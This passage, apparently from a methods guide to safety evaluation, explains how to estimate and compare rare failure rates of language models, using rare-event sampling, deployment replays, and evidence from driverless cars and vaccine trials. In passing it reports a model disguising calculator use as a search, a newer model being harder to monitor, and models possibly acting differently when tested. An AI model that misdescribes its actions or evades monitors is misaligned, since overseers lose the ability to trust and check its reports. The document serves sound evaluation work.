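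In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues describe a method that samples only from the original model, so it needs no altered version. It periodically shifts sampling effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety tasks, with both small models and modern large ones. The method still relies on recognising which partial answers are likely to fail, so a failure that begins like an ordinary answer may get little of the extra effort.

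### Lower bounds on A's failure rate

To show that B is safer than A, evaluators need an upper bound on pB that lies below a lower bound on pA. If A has no failures in testing, its lower bound is zero, so evaluators cannot rank two models when neither has failed. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obtain a lower bound above zero even when ordinary sampling finds no failures.

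Their program explores the tree of possible answers to one prompt, token by token, and follows branches that seem likely to become harmful. Whenever it finds a harmful answer, it calculates the chance that the model would produce that answer and adds it to a running total. If it finds three different harmful answers with chances of 4, 2 and 1 in 10 million, the model's failure probability on that prompt is at least 7 in 10 million. Harmful answers that the search misses can only make the true probability higher. This lower bound is therefore certain and needs no confidence level, as long as the judge is right that the counted answers are harmful.

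In the experiments, the search program and ordinary sampling each had a budget of about 1,000 tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The search program nearly always produced a lower bound above zero, but these bounds were often tiny. For Llama 3.2 3B, the highest was about 1 in 750,000, on a request for help with a serious crime. Ordinary sampling gave an upper bound of 10% in the same setting, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, on a different prompt, no lower bound was higher than about 3 in 100 trillion.

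The higher such a bound is, the fewer clean answers B needs. If A fails on a prompt at least once in 750,000 answers, about 2.2 million clean answers from B to the same prompt are enough to show at 95% confidence that B is safer on it. With the Phi-4 figure, B would need about 100 trillion. The search also covers one prompt at a time, with one set of sampling settings, and some of the judges in these experiments only looked for words on a short list. People should read the few answers that contribute most to the bound, since one false positive among them could invalidate it.

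Importance sampling also provides a lower bound, though a cruder one. Its estimate is never negative, and the estimate's average over repeated runs is at most the true failure probability. The chance that the estimate is more than 20 times too high is therefore at most 5%, by the same argument used earlier for the bettor's wealth. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a valid 95% lower bound, however badly evaluators chose the altered version.

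There is no equivalent upper bound, because an estimate can be far too low almost every time, as with version 2. Importance sampling is therefore safer to use on A than on B. Missing some of A's failures makes B harder to approve, whereas missing some of B's makes B look safer than it is.

In the example, version 1 gives an estimate of 0.1%, so the lower bound is 0.005%. If the model in the example is A, about 60,000 ordinary answers from B without a failure would put the upper bound on pB below A's lower bound. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of a false conclusion is at most 10%. To reduce that to 5%, we would divide A's estimate by 40 instead of 20 and need about 148,000 answers from B without a failure.

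### Models that evaluators can only query

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers cannot calculate P(x) or alter the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a different method called RareTrap, which changes the prompts instead. It needs a graded measure of severity and a fixed distribution of prompts, and it reaches a rare failure in stages. If each stage F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ is a more severe event contained in the one before, and the last is the failure itself, then

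p = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ given F₁) × … × Pr(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

They applied it to answers that run to 20,000 tokens or more, which waste computing power. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, it worked as follows:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 637 tokens.
2. They made random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes whose answers still reached 637 tokens, until they again had 1,000. The longest tenth of these answers had at least 1,267 tokens.
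3. They repeated this with 1,267 tokens as the minimum. This time 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, from 2,800 queries. Estimating a failure that is ten times rarer takes about 900 more queries, whereas ordinary sampling would need ten times as many as before. Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 queries to estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary sampling with that many queries would yield about one failure on average. They estimated 1.3% for GPT-5.4.

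In the four cases also tested with ordinary sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within ordinary sampling's 95% interval. The paper does not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. The failures tested were overlong and repetitive answers, which have a natural scale. Help with a weapon may have no such scale, or a model may jump from complete refusal to full compliance.

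Evaluators can compare models by testing them all on the same prompt distribution. But the prompts come from random numbers that a small language model's vocabulary turns into text, so the results do not estimate failure rates in real use. The measured gap between models also depends heavily on which small model is used. With one small model, Qwen3.8-27B gave overlong answers 55 times as often as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and with another, 13 times as often. Nemotron gave repetitive answers 1.2 times as often as Qwen with the first small model and 7 times as often with the second. The ranking on each measure stayed the same, but a claim about how many times more often one model fails could hold for only one of the two sets of prompts.

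### Forecasting from graded risk scores

A test of a thousand prompts may miss the worst of the billions that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst prompts in a larger set will be. The method starts by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful. This probability varies between prompts even if none has yet produced a harmful answer.

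They convert each probability p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/N) = a × s + b

where one prompt in N has a score of at least s. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of N. The table shows an invented example in which the line passes exactly through two measured points.

| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
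|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

The chances in the first two rows are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter when the number of prompts rises tenfold, and the forecast assumes that each further tenfold rise will shrink it by the same proportion.

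Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances that asked for instructions to make it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but ignores other ways of giving the same information.

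The test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution, and the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would extrapolate a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities for a similar forecast and reported accurate results on unseen prompts. But they split their rewordings at random between the test set and the unseen set, so nearly every unseen prompt was a rewording of a request that was also in the test.

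Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why these forecasts go wrong. Some of the error comes from chance variation in the highest test scores. Some arises when the true scores follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of some rare, risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other prompts and the forecast is too low. They tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the chance that an answer begins with an offensive word as the risk. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

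Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for a language model that had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to cross a grid without falling into traps.

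A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore allow only adjustments that would lower a risk score. With this restriction, training also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. Most of their tasks were artificial, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

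Training only one of the two models in this way would distort a comparison. If the other model's forecast remains too low because it misses that model's worst prompts, that model will look safer than it should relative to the trained one, and may wrongly appear to be the safer of the two.

### How the errors combine in a comparison

When evaluators estimate pA and pB separately, the error in the ratio pB / pA is larger than the error in either estimate. For independent estimates with small relative errors,

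(relative error of the ratio)² ≈ (relative error of pA)² + (relative error of pB)²

Two estimates with relative standard errors of 10% give a ratio with a relative standard error of about 14%. To detect a halving of the failure rate with 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, evaluators need a relative standard error of about 20% on each estimate. Importance sampling can achieve that if the altered versions cover all the important failures.

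Estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of ten are much less useful. If each of two estimates has a 95% chance of being that close, and their errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about 26. Evaluators could distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand trials from one that fails once in a million, but not from one that fails half as often. Jones and colleagues encountered this problem when they used forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more dangerous prompts for a given budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always made the more common choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

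Systematic errors may not cancel either, even if evaluators use the same method on both models. Each model needs its own altered version, and one version may cover its model's failures better than the other does.

The methods also differ in what they treat as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimates over a model's inputs from estimates over its answers to a fixed query, and adds a method that works over the model's internal activations. The next table shows what each main method covers and what access it needs.

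| Method | What it covers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Answers to fixed prompts | The model's weights |
| Search for harmful answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answers to one fixed prompt | Internal activations and output probabilities |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts from a chosen distribution | Queries only |
| Forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts like those in the test | Output probabilities, or many answers per prompt |
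| Training for better forecasts (Schwarzer and Niekum) | Prompts like those in the training | The ability to retrain the model |

Methods for fixed prompts reduce the number of samples needed on each prompt, but not the number of prompts needed. If a model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, a random set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of containing none that cause a failure. Even perfect estimates for all 313 would then give a failure rate of zero. Evaluators can average the estimates over a random sample of prompts, but they have to include the variation between prompts when they calculate the error.

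A developer can use any of these methods on its own old and new models, but an outside evaluator comparing two companies' closed models can use only those that work through queries, unless both companies provide more access. Schwarzer and Niekum also object to methods that deliberately produce many failures, because severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. If the model is an agent that can act on real systems, evaluators would need to confine the altered version at least as carefully as the original.

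## Using milder failures and records from real use

Makers of cars and vaccines also see too few catastrophes to compare, and they usually cannot alter a product to make it fail more often. Instead, they can count a milder, more common event that tends to precede the catastrophe, such as a crash that injures someone but kills no one. They can also wait until millions of people use the product and count the catastrophes that occur.

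### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

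Showing an improvement takes much more driving. If the cars' death rate is really 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles give a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. The report treats the human rate as known when calculating both figures. They are slightly too low because the report's approximation uses the cars' lower death rate to set the threshold for passing. A one-sided 5% test has to use the human rate instead, which raises the figures to about 6 billion and 13 billion miles.

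Milder events need far fewer miles, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match human drivers | Miles to show a 20% improvement, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A strong prior belief that a car is far safer than human drivers can cut the 275 million miles to 69 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that a separate safety system could justify such confidence. Many self-driving cars have one that does something simple, such as stopping the car, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods if it doesn't rely on machine learning.

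The saving disappears if someone dies during the test. A formula that Zhao and colleagues worked out in 2020 gives the extra miles needed. If one death in 10¹⁵ miles is the best any car could achieve, a death just after the 69 million miles raises the total to about 1.6 billion. A classical plan that allows one death needs only about 435 million. The strong prior belief now increases the miles needed because the worst case consistent with it is a car that is either almost perfect or barely worse than a human driver. An almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is barely worse than a human driver.

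### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares their crash rates with those of human drivers for eleven types of crash, using 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The human rates come from police records for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused an injury (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no crash type was significantly more common than for human drivers.

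Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts in the next table were calculated from its published reductions, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
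| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These data are enough for all three categories. The third is the most sensitive to missing records, because Waymo classifies those crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over this distance, and even a record of no deaths would have a 5.2% chance of occurring. Serious injuries in individual cities have the same problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and none 15% of the time.

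Human crash records are also less complete than Waymo's. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The conclusion does not depend on this correction, because the 82% reduction would still be 74% without it.

An independent analysis had the opposite problem, because its data included crashes too trivial for a person to report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American institute funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes that companies had reported involving their cars while the cars were driving themselves. Some were as slight as a scrape on the way into a parking lot. The researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting only crashes of that kind, they found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below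 that of human drivers. If the same 22% applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every reported crash would have made its rate look almost 50% higher than the human one.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Its results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, so its results do not show whether one version of the software is safer than the last. It pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would reduce statistical power. There were only three serious crashes in total, which is too few to divide among releases.

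### Trials of rare side effects

Vaccine developers have sometimes run trials large enough to count a rare harm directly. In 1999, the maker of RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States, withdrew it because it caused about one extra case of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The developers of later rotavirus vaccines therefore had to test for intussusception before approval.

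The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial, which used the conditional test to monitor safety, planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants. To pass, the vaccine also needed a 95% interval for the relative risk that stayed below 10. Among about 68,000 infants, split equally between vaccine and placebo, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the repeated checks, the relative risk was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. A trial of a second vaccine in about 63,000 infants recorded six cases with the vaccine and seven with placebo within 31 days of a dose.

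Both vaccines passed, but eleven or thirteen cases could rule out only a large increase in risk, such as RotaShield's. The vaccines do cause intussusception, in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants, but this was discovered only through American monitoring after millions of infants had received them. At those rates, the 34,000 vaccinated infants in the first trial would have had between 0.3 and 1.7 extra cases, too few to detect.

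Heart attacks and strokes are common enough for trials to use a much tighter margin. Since 2008, American regulators had asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not raise the risk of such events by 30% or more. The LEADER trial tested liraglutide against placebo in 9,340 patients with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Its planners calculated that at least 611 patients would have to have a heart attack, a stroke or a death from cardiovascular disease for the trial to have 90% power to rule out a 30% increase if the drug made no difference. The trial's length therefore depended on how many of these events had occurred as well as how much time had passed.

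Such an event occurred in 608 patients on liraglutide and 694 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occurred, was 0.87, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.97. The whole interval lay below 1.3, which made the drug non-inferior to placebo, and also below 1, which made it better. An AI evaluator who wanted the same precision for two models that each fail once in 10,000 trials would need about 3 million trials of each.

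### When a milder failure can stand in for a severe one

LEADER counted heart attacks and strokes alongside deaths because all three matter to patients. Counting a milder event only as evidence about a severe one is riskier. The milder event, often called a surrogate, is a valid substitute only if a change that makes it rarer also makes the severe event rarer. A tendency for the two to occur together is not enough.

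The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed this condition. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed these beats, then gave some of them a placebo instead. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they improved the surrogate. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking placebo.

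With self-driving cars, an obvious surrogate is the disengagement, when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found the models useful for planning road tests, but they call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. A company could reduce disengagements without making its cars safer. As the cars improve, drivers may also come to trust them too much and fail to take over when they should, which lowers the rate but raises the risk.

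For an AI model, suppose that B halves the minor failures and leaves the severe ones unchanged:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, any severity | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Severe failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 trials | 100 | 50 |
| Expected severe failures in 10,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected severe failures in 10 million uses | 100 | 100 |

If evaluators run 10,000 trials of each model and observe 100 failures from A and 50 from B, the conditional test gives a P-value below 1 in 20,000, which is very strong evidence that B fails less often. But there is an 82% chance that neither model would fail severely in the test, in which case the results would not show that B fails severely as often as A. Someone who assumed that severe failures had also halved would expect 50 of them in 10 million uses of B, when there would be 100.

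The assumption concerns the share of failures that are severe. If s is that share, then

severe failure rate = overall failure rate × s

and the ratio between the models is

severe ratio = overall ratio × (sB / sA)

In the example, one model fails half as often as the other, but s, the share of failures that are severe, is twice as high (1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000), so both models have severe failures at the same rate. Evaluators who count only minor failures are assuming that s is the same for both models. To check this directly, they would have to count severe failures, and at these rates they would need about 3.7 million trials per model to detect a halving of the severe failure rate.

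Waymo's record shows that s can change a lot. Serious or fatal crashes made up 5.7% of the injury crashes expected for human drivers (58 of 1,024), but only 1.6% of Waymo's (3 of 183). The change happened to be favourable, so the injury figures understated the improvement in serious crashes. A different mix of crashes may be part of the reason. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers.

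A language model's s could easily change in the other direction. Training on crude requests for dangerous information may stop the model from answering most of them, while a skilled attacker who never sends crude requests succeeds as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar gap between a test and separate audits. The assumption is easier to defend if severe failures can occur only after the minor one. For example, if an agent must obtain a forbidden password before it can do serious damage, halving the number of passwords it obtains should reduce the damage, unless the remaining half are the ones that make the damage possible.

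Evaluators should also count every failure at or above a chosen severity. Waymo combines serious injuries with deaths because, if serious injuries were counted alone, a change that turned them into deaths would look like an improvement. Since the combined count includes every severe failure, an upper bound on the rate of all counted failures is also a valid, though loose, upper bound on the rate of severe ones.

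### Replaying real conversations with a new model

AI developers can use records of real conversations to test a new model before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. After the release, the company grades real conversations with the new model in the same way to see how well the earlier grades predicted its behaviour.

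OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates. The median error across releases was a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replays had the right direction 84% of the time.

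The method did less well when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The replays gave a better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays did better in 8. A replay can therefore help to show that B misbehaves half as often as A, but a measured difference of 20% is well within its usual error.

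The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates, and traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

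Evaluators comparing two models can use the same check. They should replay both A and B on the same conversations instead of comparing B's replays with A's real record. If A's replayed rates don't match its real ones, the software is distorting at least one side of the comparison. Replaying both models also pairs the results. However, B has to continue from replies that A wrote, and the users' messages don't respond to what B says, so the replay can't show, for example, an attacker changing tactics after B refuses.

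Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and an untested model with access to them could do real damage. For internal coding work at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used this set-up to compare it directly with GPT-5.4 and found the new model more misaligned in most categories of these milder failures.

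Catastrophic failures are still too rare for this method to measure. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 7.4 million replies from each model, if the models' failures are unrelated. Williams and colleagues note that a million replays would probably contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%, and detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 370 million replays per model.

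Outside evaluators have no access to a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five of its models. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, estimates of misbehavior rates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could run models from different companies on the same conversations, but nobody has checked how well the results would predict real rates for companies other than OpenAI.

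### Comparing failure counts from live use

Once both models have been in use long enough, a developer can compare their records from real use. This avoids the errors of replaying, but the two models usually served different users at different times. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more over the weeks one model was deployed than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes in users' requests and in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this. If B's rate is 30% lower than A's was in the previous quarter, A's rate might have fallen just as much had A stayed in use.

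The monitor that counts failures may also catch a smaller share of the newer model's failures. OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor catches 80% of the older model's failures but only 40% of the newer model's, the newer model will appear to fail half as often even if both fail equally often.

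Developers also publish comparisons on real requests selected for difficulty. OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use and from red teaming. This is evidence about difficult requests, but it may not predict how often each model fails overall. Williams and colleagues tested whether such results predict real failure rates, using an earlier set of prompts that had made OpenAI's models misbehave. Results on those prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 out of 13 large changes in real failure rates, while replays of ordinary conversations correctly predicted 12.

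A developer could avoid the differences in users and timing by randomly assigning users to A or B during the same weeks, as in a clinical trial. Random assignment would not correct for a monitor that misses more of B's failures than A's, so people would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged replies. Random assignment would also expose some users to a model whose safety is in doubt, so it is better suited to studying milder failures than catastrophic ones.

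## When the test cases do not stand for independent cases of real use

IEC 61508, the safety standard that requires 3/L demands without a failure, attaches conditions to that number, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*: the test cases must have the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect every failure. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor comes close to meeting these conditions. It returns to the same state after each shutdown, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down, so failures are easy to recognise. Engineers ran the system at Britain's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

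Tests of language models often meet none of these conditions. Unlike reactor software, a language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Prompts from one template and repeated answers

Benchmark authors often generate many prompts from a modest number of templates. A model that handles one prompt from a template safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each further prompt adds less information than a new kind of request would. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect:

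design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same template, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. Kaur gives the example of m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, where the design effect is 1.9. A thousand prompts from 100 templates are then equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4.

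Kaur advises against putting 526 into the exact formula for the upper bound. The design effect describes how much clustering widens the spread of an average, but the exact bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, which clustering changes by a different amount. The formula also requires whole numbers. If the model had failed twice in the 1,000 trials, the adjusted number of failures would be 1.05.

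A beta-binomial model avoids both problems. It gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean p and a spread that matches ρ, and then directly calculates the chance of seeing no failures. The table shows what we can conclude from 1,000 trials with no failures, drawn from 100 templates, under different assumptions.

| How the evaluators treat the 1,000 trials | 95% upper bound |
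|---|---|
| As independent | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.43% |
| Exact formula with 526 trials | 0.57% |
| Each template as a single trial | 3.0% |

In this case the shortcut is too cautious. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,290 clean prompts from 429 templates under the beta-binomial model, but about 5,700 under the shortcut.

Choosing ρ is harder than choosing the model. A test without failures contains no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same. Evaluators can estimate ρ from milder failures that occur more often, or assume a high value to be safe. The last row of the table shows the extreme assumption, ρ = 1.

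Clustering also weakens comparisons. Five failures by A and none by B are significant only if the five failures are independent. If all five come from rewordings of one request, A has failed on one template and B on none, which is hardly evidence that B is safer.

The best remedy is to write more templates. A thousand templates with one prompt each bring the bound back to 0.30%. If a new template costs much more than another prompt from an old one, survey statisticians have a formula for the most efficient number of prompts per template:

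m = √(cost ratio × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and templates that cost 100 times as much as prompts, the answer is 30.

Multiple answers to the same prompt are also clustered. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to each of four small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token.) A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single answer matched the verdict from all the samples 92.5% of the time.

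A single answer to a prompt can therefore be misleading, but most prompts received the same label all 20 times, so the extra answers added little. The prompts with inconsistent labels were concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label, but this happened for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 answers to each of 90 prompts at temperature 0. A small Gemma model from Google gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B 1.3% of the time, a ratio of about 4. Counting every failure to refuse raised the ratio to 11, and counting incoherent text as well lowered it to 2.5.

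The 9,000 answers per model carry only about as much information as 830 independent trials if ρ is 0.1, and about 180 if it is 0.5. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated answers could make error estimates too optimistic. For a comparison of temperatures, the paper's error bars come from resampling whole prompts instead of single answers, which accounts for differences between prompts. This method works only if the data include some failures. If there are none, every resample also has none, and the error bar has zero width.

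### When more clean trials lower confidence

Evaluators may think that their trials are probably independent without being sure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what they can then conclude. Their model has a second parameter, λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean trials is

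(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the outcome never changes, so a model that passes its first trial passes all of them. A model with a 1% failure rate would then have a 99% chance of passing a test of any length.

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case that a small doubt about independence allows. The table applies their formula to a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a Beta(1, 2000) prior, assuming the evaluators assign a 5% probability to positive correlation.

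| Clean trials | Probability that p is below the limit, if trials are independent | In the worst case, with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 28% |

As trials without a failure accumulate, confidence in the model rises at first and then falls. If the trials are independent, even a good model is likely to fail at least once in 100,000 of them, so a clean record starts to look like the result of testing that would give clean results however bad the model was. Salako and Zhao suggest that the cases may be too easy or that the checker may miss failures. They prove that any doubt of this kind, however small, eventually drives confidence towards zero. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that a failure makes the next one less likely, had no visible effect.

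This is a worst case, and evaluators do not have to believe it. In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, the fall is much less severe for someone who gives some probability to the system having no faults, though few people could defend that belief about a language model. So after a very long run of cases without a failure, evaluators learn more by checking the test itself than by adding more cases.

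*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests in which failures occur. In some scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with some. An isolated failure shows that outcomes can change from one trial to the next and that the checker can detect a failure. Evaluators can get part of this benefit by including cases that a reference model is known to fail.

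### Errors by the judge

A judge that misses failures makes a model look safer than it is. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a model that fails at rate p has a detected failure rate of 0.8 × p. A test that allows no detected failures then needs about 3.75/L trials, instead of 3/L, to show that the true failure rate is below a limit L. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,744 trials instead of 2,995. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the test needs about 6/L trials.

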